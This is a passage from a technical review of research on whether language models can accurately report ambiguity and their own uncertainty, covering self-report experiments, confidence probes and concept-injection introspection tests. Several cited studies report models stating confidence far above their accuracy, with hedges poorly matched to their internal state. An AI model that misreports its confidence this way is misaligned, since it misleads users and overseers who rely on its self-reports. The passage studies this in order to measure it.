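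Su and Cardie found, unexpectedly, that adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models better at recognising unambiguous questions but no better at recognising ambiguous ones. The models also asked for clarification even less often. The researchers suspect that the passages serve as a cue that the question has an answer.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ambiguous requests in simulated conversations, without telling them that the requests were ambiguous. These newer models also usually tried to answer without asking for clarification, and they often assumed the wrong interpretation.

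Recent models do much better when they know that a text contains ambiguities. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), each task contained three planted ambiguities, and the models had to name exactly three types. About 88 per cent of the types GPT-5.1 named were correct, compared with about 92 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the models knew how many to look for, these scores don't show how often they would find ambiguity in a clear text. The yes-or-no tests described above used small or older models, so it remains unclear how well the best current models can tell ambiguous texts from clear ones.

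### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning may be one reason why models commit to an interpretation so readily. It is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Mo and colleagues had both kinds of model translate Chinese sentences into English 50 times each. They grouped the translations by meaning and calculated:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × log p(meaning)

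Here p(meaning) is the share of translations with that meaning. The entropy is zero if all 50 translations have the same meaning, and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if they split evenly between two meanings.

| Model | Base, ambiguous | Base, unambiguous | Tuned, ambiguous | Tuned, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.55 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
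| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences in every model, and tuning greatly reduced entropy. Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident, and they point out that the absolute gap between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences also shrinks. But entropy fell by a similar proportion for both kinds. It was 19 to 24 per cent higher for ambiguous sentences before tuning and 16 to 33 per cent higher afterwards. Tuning seems to have made the translations more uniform in general, without specifically removing uncertainty about ambiguous sentences.

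Tuning can still drastically change how a model translates a single phrase. One Chinese phrase can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the first meaning in 46 per cent of its translations and the second in 36 per cent. The tuned version gave the second every time, so tuning did not simply reinforce the base model's more common meaning.

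A model can translate an ambiguous phrase the same way every time and still represent another reading that rarely determines its output. If tuning also reduces the competition between readings inside the model, a tuned model could be right to report that it was sure about an ambiguous phrase. Researchers should therefore compare a tuned model's self-reports with its own activations, not the base model's.

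### Questions about the text and questions about the model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a question's "world ambiguity", the number of correct answers it allows, from its "model ambiguity", the number of those answers that a particular model can give. In their example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, its answers cannot vary between the two actors, even though the question is ambiguous.

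To estimate model ambiguity, Tang and colleagues ask a model to list possible answers and to write a more specific question for each. They keep an answer if the model reliably gives it in response to its specific question. This shows which answers the model can produce when asked for alternatives, but not how much weight each had when the model first read the original question, since a model that knows two possible answers may have considered only one.

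Another Chinese phrase from the translation experiment can mean either "it protects the weak" or "it is the weak who protect it". All eight models for which Mo and colleagues give a breakdown chose the first meaning in at least 92 per cent of their translations, and none chose the second. The models' output therefore shows almost no uncertainty about who protects whom, even though the phrase is ambiguous.

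A complete garden-path sentence can show the opposite pattern. "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer" has only one grammatical structure, but a model may have been unsure when it reached "bill". The correct answers to the two questions therefore vary independently:

| Text | Inside the model | Is the text ambiguous? | Were you unsure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man saw the woman with the telescope. | Both readings are strong. | Yes | Yes |
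| The man saw the woman with the telescope. | One reading dominates. | Yes | No |
| After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer. | Both readings are strong at "bill". | No | Yes, at "bill" |

The experiments in this section only asked models whether a text was ambiguous or looked at how they responded to it. A model could do well in all of them without reporting anything about its own state. Even its answer to "Were you unsure?" could simply repeat what textbooks say about the sentence.

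## Asking models about their own probabilities and confidence

Language models give every word a probability, so researchers can ask a model about those probabilities and compare its answers with the actual numbers. In an early attempt, *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) showed six models whole sentences and asked them to list the words from least to most probable in context. The rank correlation between these lists and the models' own surprisal was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The models, which included two versions of GPT-3.5, are now very old. They may also have failed because sorting many words is hard, rather than because they misjudged their own probabilities.

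*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made the task easier by having models choose between two sentences or two words. Its items were not ambiguous, but the design suits ambiguous fragments well because they also offer two alternatives.

### One preference, measured in two ways

In the grammar experiment, each item was a pair of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The direct score comes from the model's probabilities for the two sentences:

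direct score = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A positive score means that the model finds S₁ more probable, and a larger score means a stronger preference.

The prompted score comes from asking the model, for example, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Since a model may favour one of these answers whatever the sentences are, Song and colleagues asked each question in both orders and took the average:

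prompted score = ½ × {[log P("1") − log P("2")] with S₁ first + [log P("2") − log P("1")] with S₂ first}

In an invented example, the first bracket is 2.0 and the second is −1.0. The model favored "1" both times, but more strongly when "1" stood for S₁. Averaging cancels the preference for "1" and leaves a mild preference of 0.5 for S₁.

Both scores would work for a garden-path fragment such as "After the politician signed the bill". The direct score could compare the model's probabilities for a comma and "was" as the next word or mark, and the prompted score could use the model's answer when asked which of the two is more likely to come next.

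Song and colleagues tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs of sentences. All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance on both scores, so they must have understood the question to some degree. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct score, and larger models did better on the prompted score.

However, the two scores often favoured different sentences. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

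kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each score picked the grammatical sentence 85 per cent of the time, the two would agree on 74.5 per cent of pairs by chance (0.85² + 0.15²), and a kappa of 0.25 would correspond to agreement on about 81 per cent. Most of that agreement would come from both scores usually being right.

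### Why the comparison needs a twin

A model's reports of its own probabilities could be inaccurate and still be closer to those probabilities than to another model's. This can look like privileged access but could have a simpler explanation. In the invented example below, three models give different weights to the object reading of four fragments, and researchers ask model A what weight it gave each one. All figures are percentages.

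| Fragment | Model A's answer | Model A's weight | Unrelated model's weight | Twin's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | 85 | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| While the man hunted the deer | 75 | 70 | 80 | 72 |
| While the boy washed the dog | 35 | 40 | 70 | 41 |
| While Anna dressed the baby | 25 | 20 | 40 | 17 |
| Average distance from model A's answers | | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Model A's answers are four times closer to its own weights than to the unrelated model's. But they are just as close to the weights of its twin, a model trained on the same text in a different order. Model A has no access to the twin's activations, so answers can come this close to a model's weights without access to that model. Both models learned from the same text how often "hunted" and "washed" take an object, and model A could have based its answers on that knowledge. The answers would be evidence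 of privileged access only if they were closer to model A's weights than to the twin's.

Song and colleagues applied this test by correlating each model's prompted scores with the direct scores of every model, including itself. They then checked whether models predicted themselves better than expected from their similarity to other models. The most similar models were versions of OLMo, an open model family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each size had three versions trained on the same data in different orders, and a final version with averaged weights.

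Items on which all models agree cannot reveal privileged access, because an answer that fits one model also fits the others. Song and colleagues therefore limited their main grammar analysis to the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed.

They ran a second experiment with a simpler task, choosing the next word. For example, a model had to say whether "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing" continues with "marriage" or "fielder". There were 1,000 such items from Wikipedia and 1,000 from news articles. Another 2,000 items consisted of nonsense sentences or random words, where neither continuation is correct, so a model's answers and probabilities cannot agree merely because both are right.

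The table shows how well the OLMo models' answers predicted direct scores. The "other OLMo models" include those of the other size.

| Material | Correlation with other OLMo models' direct scores | Correlation with the model's own direct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with some disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
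| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all 21 models, a model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so the answers contained information about probabilities. But after Song and colleagues adjusted for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The same was true among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

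### How far the negative result reaches

Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result. Their test requires a model's probabilities, which most commercial providers do not reveal. Other tests of privileged access, including some on models trained to predict their own behaviour, have produced more positive results.

The twins also leave little room for an advantage to show. Suppose that a model's answers have a correlation of 0.15 with its own direct scores, and that these scores have a correlation of 0.95 with its twin's. If the answers depended only on the model's own probabilities and random noise, their correlation with the twin's scores would be:

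0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.143

The model would then predict itself better by less than 0.01, no more than some of the differences in the table. The comparison with twins could therefore miss privileged access when answers are this noisy. Comparisons with less similar models leave more room for an advantage. The models showed none there either, but those comparisons rely on a statistical correction for similarity. For ambiguous items, a stronger test would use fragments on which the twins clearly favour different readings.

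Another limitation is that five of the eight grammar prompts asked about English, as in "Which sentence is grammatically correct?", and only three asked which sentence the model itself would produce. A model can answer the first kind correctly from its knowledge of grammar alone. The main analysis averages over all the prompts, so it does not show whether models did better when the question was about them. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how models answer questions like "Is this sentence ambiguous?" than of how they answer questions like "Were you unsure?"

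### Hedging and repeated answers

Models can also express uncertainty without mentioning probabilities, through hedges such as "I think" or "possibly". To check whether the hedges are accurate, researchers ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a measure that compares two quantities for each claim in an answer:

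- confidence = 1 − the share of repeated answers that contradict the claim
- decisiveness = the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by its wording

A language model usually plays the part of the reader. The agreement between the two is:

agreement = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model answers "I think he was born in 1961", and one of ten repeated answers contradicts this. Its confidence is then 0.9. If a reader takes "I think" to mean a probability of 0.7, the two numbers differ by 0.2, so their agreement is 0.8. Yona and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but it measures only how accurately the wording reports the model's confidence.

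A model that is nearly always consistent could score well by always sounding certain, so the final score gives equal weight to each level of confidence. Yona and colleagues report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that a model's hedging is unrelated to its confidence. They conclude that hedging and confidence are only weakly aligned.

Even that may be too generous. A score of 0.5 is what a model gets if it always sounds completely certain, because its average distance from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Other kinds of unvarying language score higher:

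| How sure the model always sounds | Average distance from its confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80 per cent | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.75 |

None of these models adjusts its wording to its confidence. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges more when it is less confident, unless researchers also know how decisive the model usually sounds. Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence would avoid this problem.

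A model could also score low because it uses hedges consistently but differently from people. The reader interprets "perhaps" as people would, but the model might use it when its answers hardly vary. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They defined the meaning of a hedge as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge.

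These meanings were fairly stable within a set of questions. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict a model's confidence in other sentences, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 for sentences from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for sentences from different sets. The meanings of different hedges were also close together, although the models' actual confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1.

Eleven of the 13 models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets, with rank correlations of at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B. In these two models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. An experiment on ambiguous sentences would therefore do better to ask for a number than to interpret the difference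 between "probably" and "perhaps".

### Where stated confidence comes from

Some researchers have looked inside models for the source of the models' stated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence is the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match how often answers with that probability are correct. For stated confidence, the model saw the question again with its own answer and rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

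The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. To find out why, Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3's activations at the last token before the answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation between questions that a predictor explains.

| | Stated confidence | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the activations | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Gain from adding the activations to the other confidence measure | 0.27 | 0.45 |
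| Gain from adding the other confidence measure to the activations | under 0.003 | under 0.003 |

The activations contained almost all the information that each measure gave about the other, and much more. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two measures are partly independent readouts of one richer representation of confidence. If so, a model's report about an ambiguous sentence could disagree with its next-word probabilities and still match its activations.

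But the model rated its answer in a separate run, so the activations that the probes used could not have directly caused the rating. The activations and the rating may both depend on the question, for instance on whether it mentions an obscure person.

Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 when it could decline to answer. Steering towards low confidence made it decline 66.5 per cent of the questions, and steering towards high confidence only 7 per cent. This is causal evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the researchers did not measure its effect on stated confidence. They had found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore partly represent declining itself. The same may be true of the neurons that influence whether models answer ambiguous questions.

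Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied the statement itself. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the prompt with the correct one and compared the two runs. They measured the model's tendency to give a high rating as follows:

rating tendency = average logit of high ratings (70 to 99) − average logit of low ratings (0 to 30)

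A logit is the number a model computes for each possible next token before converting it into a probability. To find what inflates the ratings, Zhao and colleagues selected questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and for which the correct answer sharply lowered this measure. They traced the effect to less than 0.6 per cent of the connections between the model's components. Removing these connections cut the measure by 74 to 79 per cent. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

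Steering ten of these components reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B. But a small gap does not mean that the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that is right 60 per cent of the time can close the gap by stating 60 per cent for every answer.

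Zhao and colleagues stress that their measure captures stated confidence, not the model's underlying uncertainty. The two can diverge if some components raise the confidence rating regardless of how uncertain the model is. If similar components affect reports about ambiguity, a model could represent strong competition between two readings and still report that it is nearly certain. Researchers should therefore check whether the model's reports change with the strength of the competition, as well as how far off they are.

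In other cases, the ratings hardly vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7 per cent of its answers to trivia questions. A correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one only 55 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best probe on the model's activations reached 84 per cent. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that was largely missing from the ratings, although the probe had the advantage of labelled training examples.

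Cacioli then trained the model to state confidence values based on how often it had answered each question correctly in ten attempts. The first version, planned in advance, failed because nearly all the training examples had high confidence. A second version, which included low-confidence examples, raised the figure to 77 per cent on new questions, but the model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5 or 95 per cent. Training with shuffled confidence values had no such effect, so the model had learned something about which answers were likely to be correct. It may have learned to use its internal state, or only to recognise the kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

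### Confidence in an answer and uncertainty between readings

These results on stated confidence apply only partly to ambiguous language, because they concern the chance that an answer is correct. A model can be sure that "She saw the mouse" is ambiguous, and be right, because both meanings remain possible. It can also be very unsure when an obscure television series began, even though that question has only one reading. Yona and colleagues note that a single confidence figure cannot show whether a model is unsure because the prompt is ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge. They want models to distinguish the two in words, as in "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall". Experimenters studying ambiguity should therefore name both readings and ask the model how it divided its confidence between them.

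Researchers can check a model's confidence in a factual answer against how often such answers are correct, but they cannot check its report about "She saw the mouse" this way, because the sentence has no single correct reading. A garden-path sentence does have a correct reading, but a model that reports first favouring the wrong one may still be describing its own processing accurately. Researchers also cannot use repeated answers in place of an internal measurement, because a reading may be active inside the model without ever determining its output.

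The two kinds of uncertainty may also arise at different points. In Gemma 3, the activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, contained almost no information about either measure of confidence, so the model's confidence seems to have emerged only as it processed the options. But competition between the two structures of "After the politician signed the bill" can exist at "bill", before anyone has asked a question. Probes that predict confidence just before an answer therefore do not show whether a model can retrieve this earlier state when asked about it.

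## Testing whether a report comes from the internal state

A report about ambiguity is grounded only if the competition between readings helps cause the report. Nobody has tested this with ambiguous fragments, but Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with factual questions in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", followed by a question about the capital. The model has two incompatible answers, Paris from its training and New York from the prompt, much as it has two readings of "the bill".

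### Measuring two rival answers

The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took the activations at each word of this reasoning, in a range of layers, and copied them one at a time into a separate run. That run contained the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied activations replaced those at "x". If the model went on to mention Paris, the activations counted as representing Paris. The dominance of an answer is the share of activations that count:

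dominance(Paris) = activations that lead the model to mention Paris / all activations tested

The researchers call the two answers "beliefs", but they mean only that the model represents an answer and that this guides its output.

Dominance revealed competing answers that did not show in the output. It predicted the final answer in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning. In 64 per cent of the cases where a model rejected the false claim, it had still represented the false answer strongly, although the probabilities at the moment of answering showed no trace of it. A self-report about ambiguity would be most useful in cases like these, where the output probabilities do not reveal the competing answer.

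Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also defined a score for the conflict between two answers at a given word:

conflict = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × (1 − |*d*₁ − *d*₂|)

*d*₁ and *d*₂ are the dominance of each answer at that word. The conflict is 0.27 if they are 0.6 and 0.5, but only 0.02 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. The same formula could measure competition between readings. It would distinguish two equally strong meanings from two absent ones, which the lean of a homograph does not.

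Llama 3.3 70B followed its instructions more closely when conflict was high. When told to follow the user if sources disagreed, it gave the false answer in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict cases. When told to trust its own knowledge, it gave the false answer in 11 per cent of low-conflict cases and 7 per cent of high-conflict cases. The researchers then increased the conflict by strengthening both answers in the model's activations without changing the text. Llama switched to the false answer 10.3 per cent of the time when its instructions favoured that answer and 1.4 per cent of the time when they opposed it. The researchers suggest that the model tracks conflict and uses it to decide how closely to follow the instruction. However, an instruction to follow the user may already bring the model close to switching, so any change to its activations would have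 a larger effect.

### What the words alone can predict

The researchers asked models about the dominance of each answer, but did not ask them to report the conflict. They sorted the dominance values into three levels, showed a model 30 questions labelled with their levels, and asked it for the level of new questions. The prompt explained the labels only as a score for the activation of the model's "brain". The models did better than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

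Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the models needed any access to their own states to do this. They trained probes whose only input was two names from each item, such as "France" and "New York", represented by the numbers a model assigns to words before its first layer processes them. The probes received no other part of the prompt and no indication that it contained a false claim. The table gives the percentage of levels predicted correctly.

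| Model | Answer | Model's own predictions | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | True | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | False | 42 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | True | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | False | 54 | 55 |

Such a probe is a text-only baseline, a predictor that uses the input but not the activations that the report is meant to describe. Singh and colleagues suspect that it detects how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. The comparison shows that a predictor without access to the model's later activations can do as well as the models, so their success isn't evidence that they have such access. It doesn't show that the models relied on the names, because the probes learned from 450 labelled questions and the models were given only 30.

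Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict where their activations fell along a direction related to moral judgement. When Singh and colleagues used a direction derived from randomly shuffled labels, and so unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common label. A model that could read its activations freely should have been able to learn this direction too. The models may still have access to directions that carry meaning, but the original experiment cannot distinguish such access from understanding the sentences.

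The experiment on rival answers has another gap between state and report. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured dominance while a model wrote out its reasoning, but the model predicted the level of dominance in a new run, immediately after reading the question. The activations that the label described did not exist in that run, so the prediction could at most depend on similar activations that arose when the model read the question again.

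Two further results provide better evidence of access. First, on 356 questions where Gemma and Llama differed in dominance, each model predicted its own levels better than the other's. Gemma and Llama are unrelated, though, so this comparison lacks the twin-model control that Song and colleagues used. Second, activations that represented the false answer were inserted while the model read the question. This raised the share of questions for which Gemma predicted high dominance for that answer from 17 to 47 per cent. Across both models, the insertion moved the predicted level an average of 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for activations representing something unrelated.

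Since the words stayed the same, the predictions must have depended on the activations. Singh and colleagues accept this, but point out that a model estimating the level from the names would also use its activations, so disturbing them would change the estimate. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary processing of the inserted content could explain the shift.

They also tested sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen", where "it" could grammatically refer to the bee or the flower. Gemma predicted the right level 39 to 43 per cent of the time. Llama did so only 34 to 35 per cent of the time, and inserting activations had no clear effect on its predictions. Both candidates appear in the text and are often closely related, which makes them hard to separate inside the model. Llama's dominance values also hardly varied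 from sentence to sentence, so there was little for it to report.

The measure relies on the model naming what it represents, which limits how far it can be transferred. Naming should work for a homograph like "bill", which can mean a law or a beak. A grammatical structure has no such name, so garden-path fragments need probes or features instead. The text-only baseline transfers easily. For "After the politician signed the bill", it could use the verb, the noun and how often "signed" takes an object. A model's reports would then have to predict the competition at "bill" better than the baseline does.

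### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. One of them, privileged access, requires that the report depend on something about the internal state that the input doesn't reveal. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing models with their twins. The text-only baseline tests the same condition with less work.

The other condition is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation of another internal state. Everything a language model does uses activations, so using them is not enough to meet this condition. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it relies on activations that represent the review's tone, but that does not mean it is examining them. Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed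 a certain size. The rule might be right nearly every time, and the alteration would cause its output, but nothing in the rule would represent the activations as altered.

A similar rule could produce reports about ambiguity, for example if a model outputs "unsure" whenever no single next word is very probable. Its reports would be based on something internal and would often be accurate, but they would not distinguish competition between readings from ordinary uncertainty about wording. Singh and colleagues recommend looking for cases where either the suspected cue or the state is present without the other. Here, researchers could use fragments with one reading but many possible next words, and fragments with two readings but only a few possible next words.

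Passing such a test would still not prove that the report came from a second-order process. Such a process matters more for the claim that a model introspects in something like the human sense than for relying on the model's statements about its uncertainty, which need to be accurate and grounded in its internal state.

### Inserting a concept into a model

Researchers can get around the text-only baseline by changing a model's activations while keeping the text the same. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about constellations", subtracted the average of its activations for other words, and treated the difference as a direction representing constellations. He then told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activations, added the direction in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

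A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and, before using the word for it, said it had noticed a thought. With the insertion at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, neither model claimed to notice an inserted thought. The models usually missed insertions that were too weak, and they rambled about the concept or produced garbled text when the insertion was too strong. In one failed trial with "ocean", Claude said that it noticed nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

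The order of detection and naming matters because Lindsey requires a metacognitive representation in addition to accuracy, grounding and internality. The model must register something about its own state before putting it into words, which is close to the second-order condition. Otherwise, a model might say "I am thinking about love" simply because an insertion has made "love" the most probable next word. Lindsey didn't identify a metacognitive representation, but argues that saying "yes, I notice a thought" takes an extra step that naming the concept does not.

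He also ruled out some simpler explanations. Inserted concepts did not make Claude answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so they did not create a general bias towards yes. To test whether Claude was claiming to notice a thought as an excuse to mention the concept, he used another prompt that let it name any concept if it noticed nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected insertions 18 per cent of the time.

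Two of his other experiments are closer to a question about "the bill", because they concern a state at an earlier point in the text. In the first, Lindsey inserted a concept into Claude's activations while it read an unrelated sentence. All the models could both name the concept and copy out the sentence correctly more often than chance. In the second, he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had inserted the concept of bread into the activations before that word. Its answer therefore depended on activations from before the question, as a grounded report about a first reading would have to.

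### Noticing a concept or noticing that something is odd

In Lindsey's main experiment, "a concept was inserted" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with sentences like "You are obsessed with sushi". They did not edit the activations in these trials, so a model that detects insertions should not report one.

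Several open models reported an inserted thought when they had only been given a prompt. Gemma 3 27B did so in 49 per cent of trials with only the prompt, compared with 11 per cent of trials with an insertion. In this version of the test, however, the model could choose only between an inserted thought and nothing. A model told to obsess about sushi could reasonably say that a researcher had planted the thought.

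Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, manipulation of the prompt. The table gives the results, as percentages of answers, for Llama 3.1 70B with one of two wordings.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Inserted thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Inserted a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

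With one wording, Llama usually noticed that something had happened after an insertion but mostly did not after a manipulated prompt, so it was not equally sensitive to everything unusual. However, after an insertion it was about as likely to attribute the disturbance to the prompt as to the activations, so it could not tell where the disturbance came from. With the other wording, it chose "inserted thought" too often and distinguished the conditions barely better than chance.

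Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, question a different part of the claim. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models, which could detect an insertion without reliably identifying the inserted concept. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an insertion than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. Similarly, when a variant of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals wrongly claimed to notice a thought in Lindsey's work, "apple" was one of its two most frequent choices.

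Of the two objections, the one about the source of a disturbance matters little for ambiguous items. If steering and a changed verb both increase the competition between readings at "bill", accurately reported uncertainty should rise in both cases. The objection about content is more serious, because a model that detects only that something is odd cannot report which readings are competing. Researchers could test for this by steering an unrelated direction with equal force, which should leave the reported uncertainty between the two readings unchanged.

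The tests would also have to allow for guessing. A model that guesses common concepts may also guess common readings, and it would often be right, because the common reading is often the one it favours. The informative trials are those in which steering strengthens the rarer reading, such as the beak meaning of "bill". A model that still names the usual meaning in those trials is probably guessing.

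### How models detect a change

Defenders of model introspection have begun to trace how an inserted concept leads to a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found "gate" features in late layers that produce a default answer of "No". An inserted concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, which allows the model to report that it noticed something. Detection varied greatly between concepts, and the model they studied detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials but "monuments" in none, apparently because "monuments" did not suppress the gates enough.

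*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that leaves less room for interpretation. Each prompt listed ten labelled words. The researchers either inserted a concept at one of the words or did nothing, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not base it on text it had already written. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for picking a word at random. When nothing was inserted, they correctly answered "none" 63 to 89 per cent of the time.

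Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the units within an attention step that each gather information from earlier tokens. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which word it names. To test this division, the researchers gave the gate heads activations from an insertion at one word and the router heads activations from an insertion at another. The models named the word used for the router heads in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the word used for the gate heads in 3 to 5 per cent. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal activations, the models often answered "none" even when the router heads still carried the location.

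Zou and colleagues also tested whether models merely notice that something is odd. They inserted random directions of the same size as the concepts. The models located these in at most 7 per cent of trials and reported a change about as often as when nothing had been inserted. The researchers conclude that the models respond to what is inserted and not simply to the size of the disturbance.

The control is less decisive than it seems. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, and kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately in preliminary tests. They did not select the random directions this way, and later layers may barely respond to most of them. The models also only had to locate the change, so the experiment does not address Lederman and Mahowald's objection that models often cannot identify what changed.

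Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal, causes the report and does not translate directly into the answer. They argue that the gate heads meet the last requirement because information about the location alone does not produce a report. Singh and colleagues could reply that one part of a simple mechanism might trigger the answer while another supplies the location, without either part representing the model's state as such.

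The gates are a reason to be careful with negative answers about ambiguous items. A model's report that it was sure about "the bill" may be a default answer that the competition was too weak to override. The gate heads also detect some changes more readily than others. Concepts that models located more accurately caused changes in these heads only 8 to 22 per cent larger than other concepts did, but the heads picked them up 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. Two fragments could therefore show the same competition according to a probe but differ in how much of it reaches the report.

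Researchers could also adapt the location task. They would give a model a passage with several homographs, use steering to increase the competition between meanings at one of them, and ask the model where it was least sure of the meaning. The text would be the same whichever homograph they chose, so the model could not infer the answer from the passage or from grammar books.

### Asking changes the state

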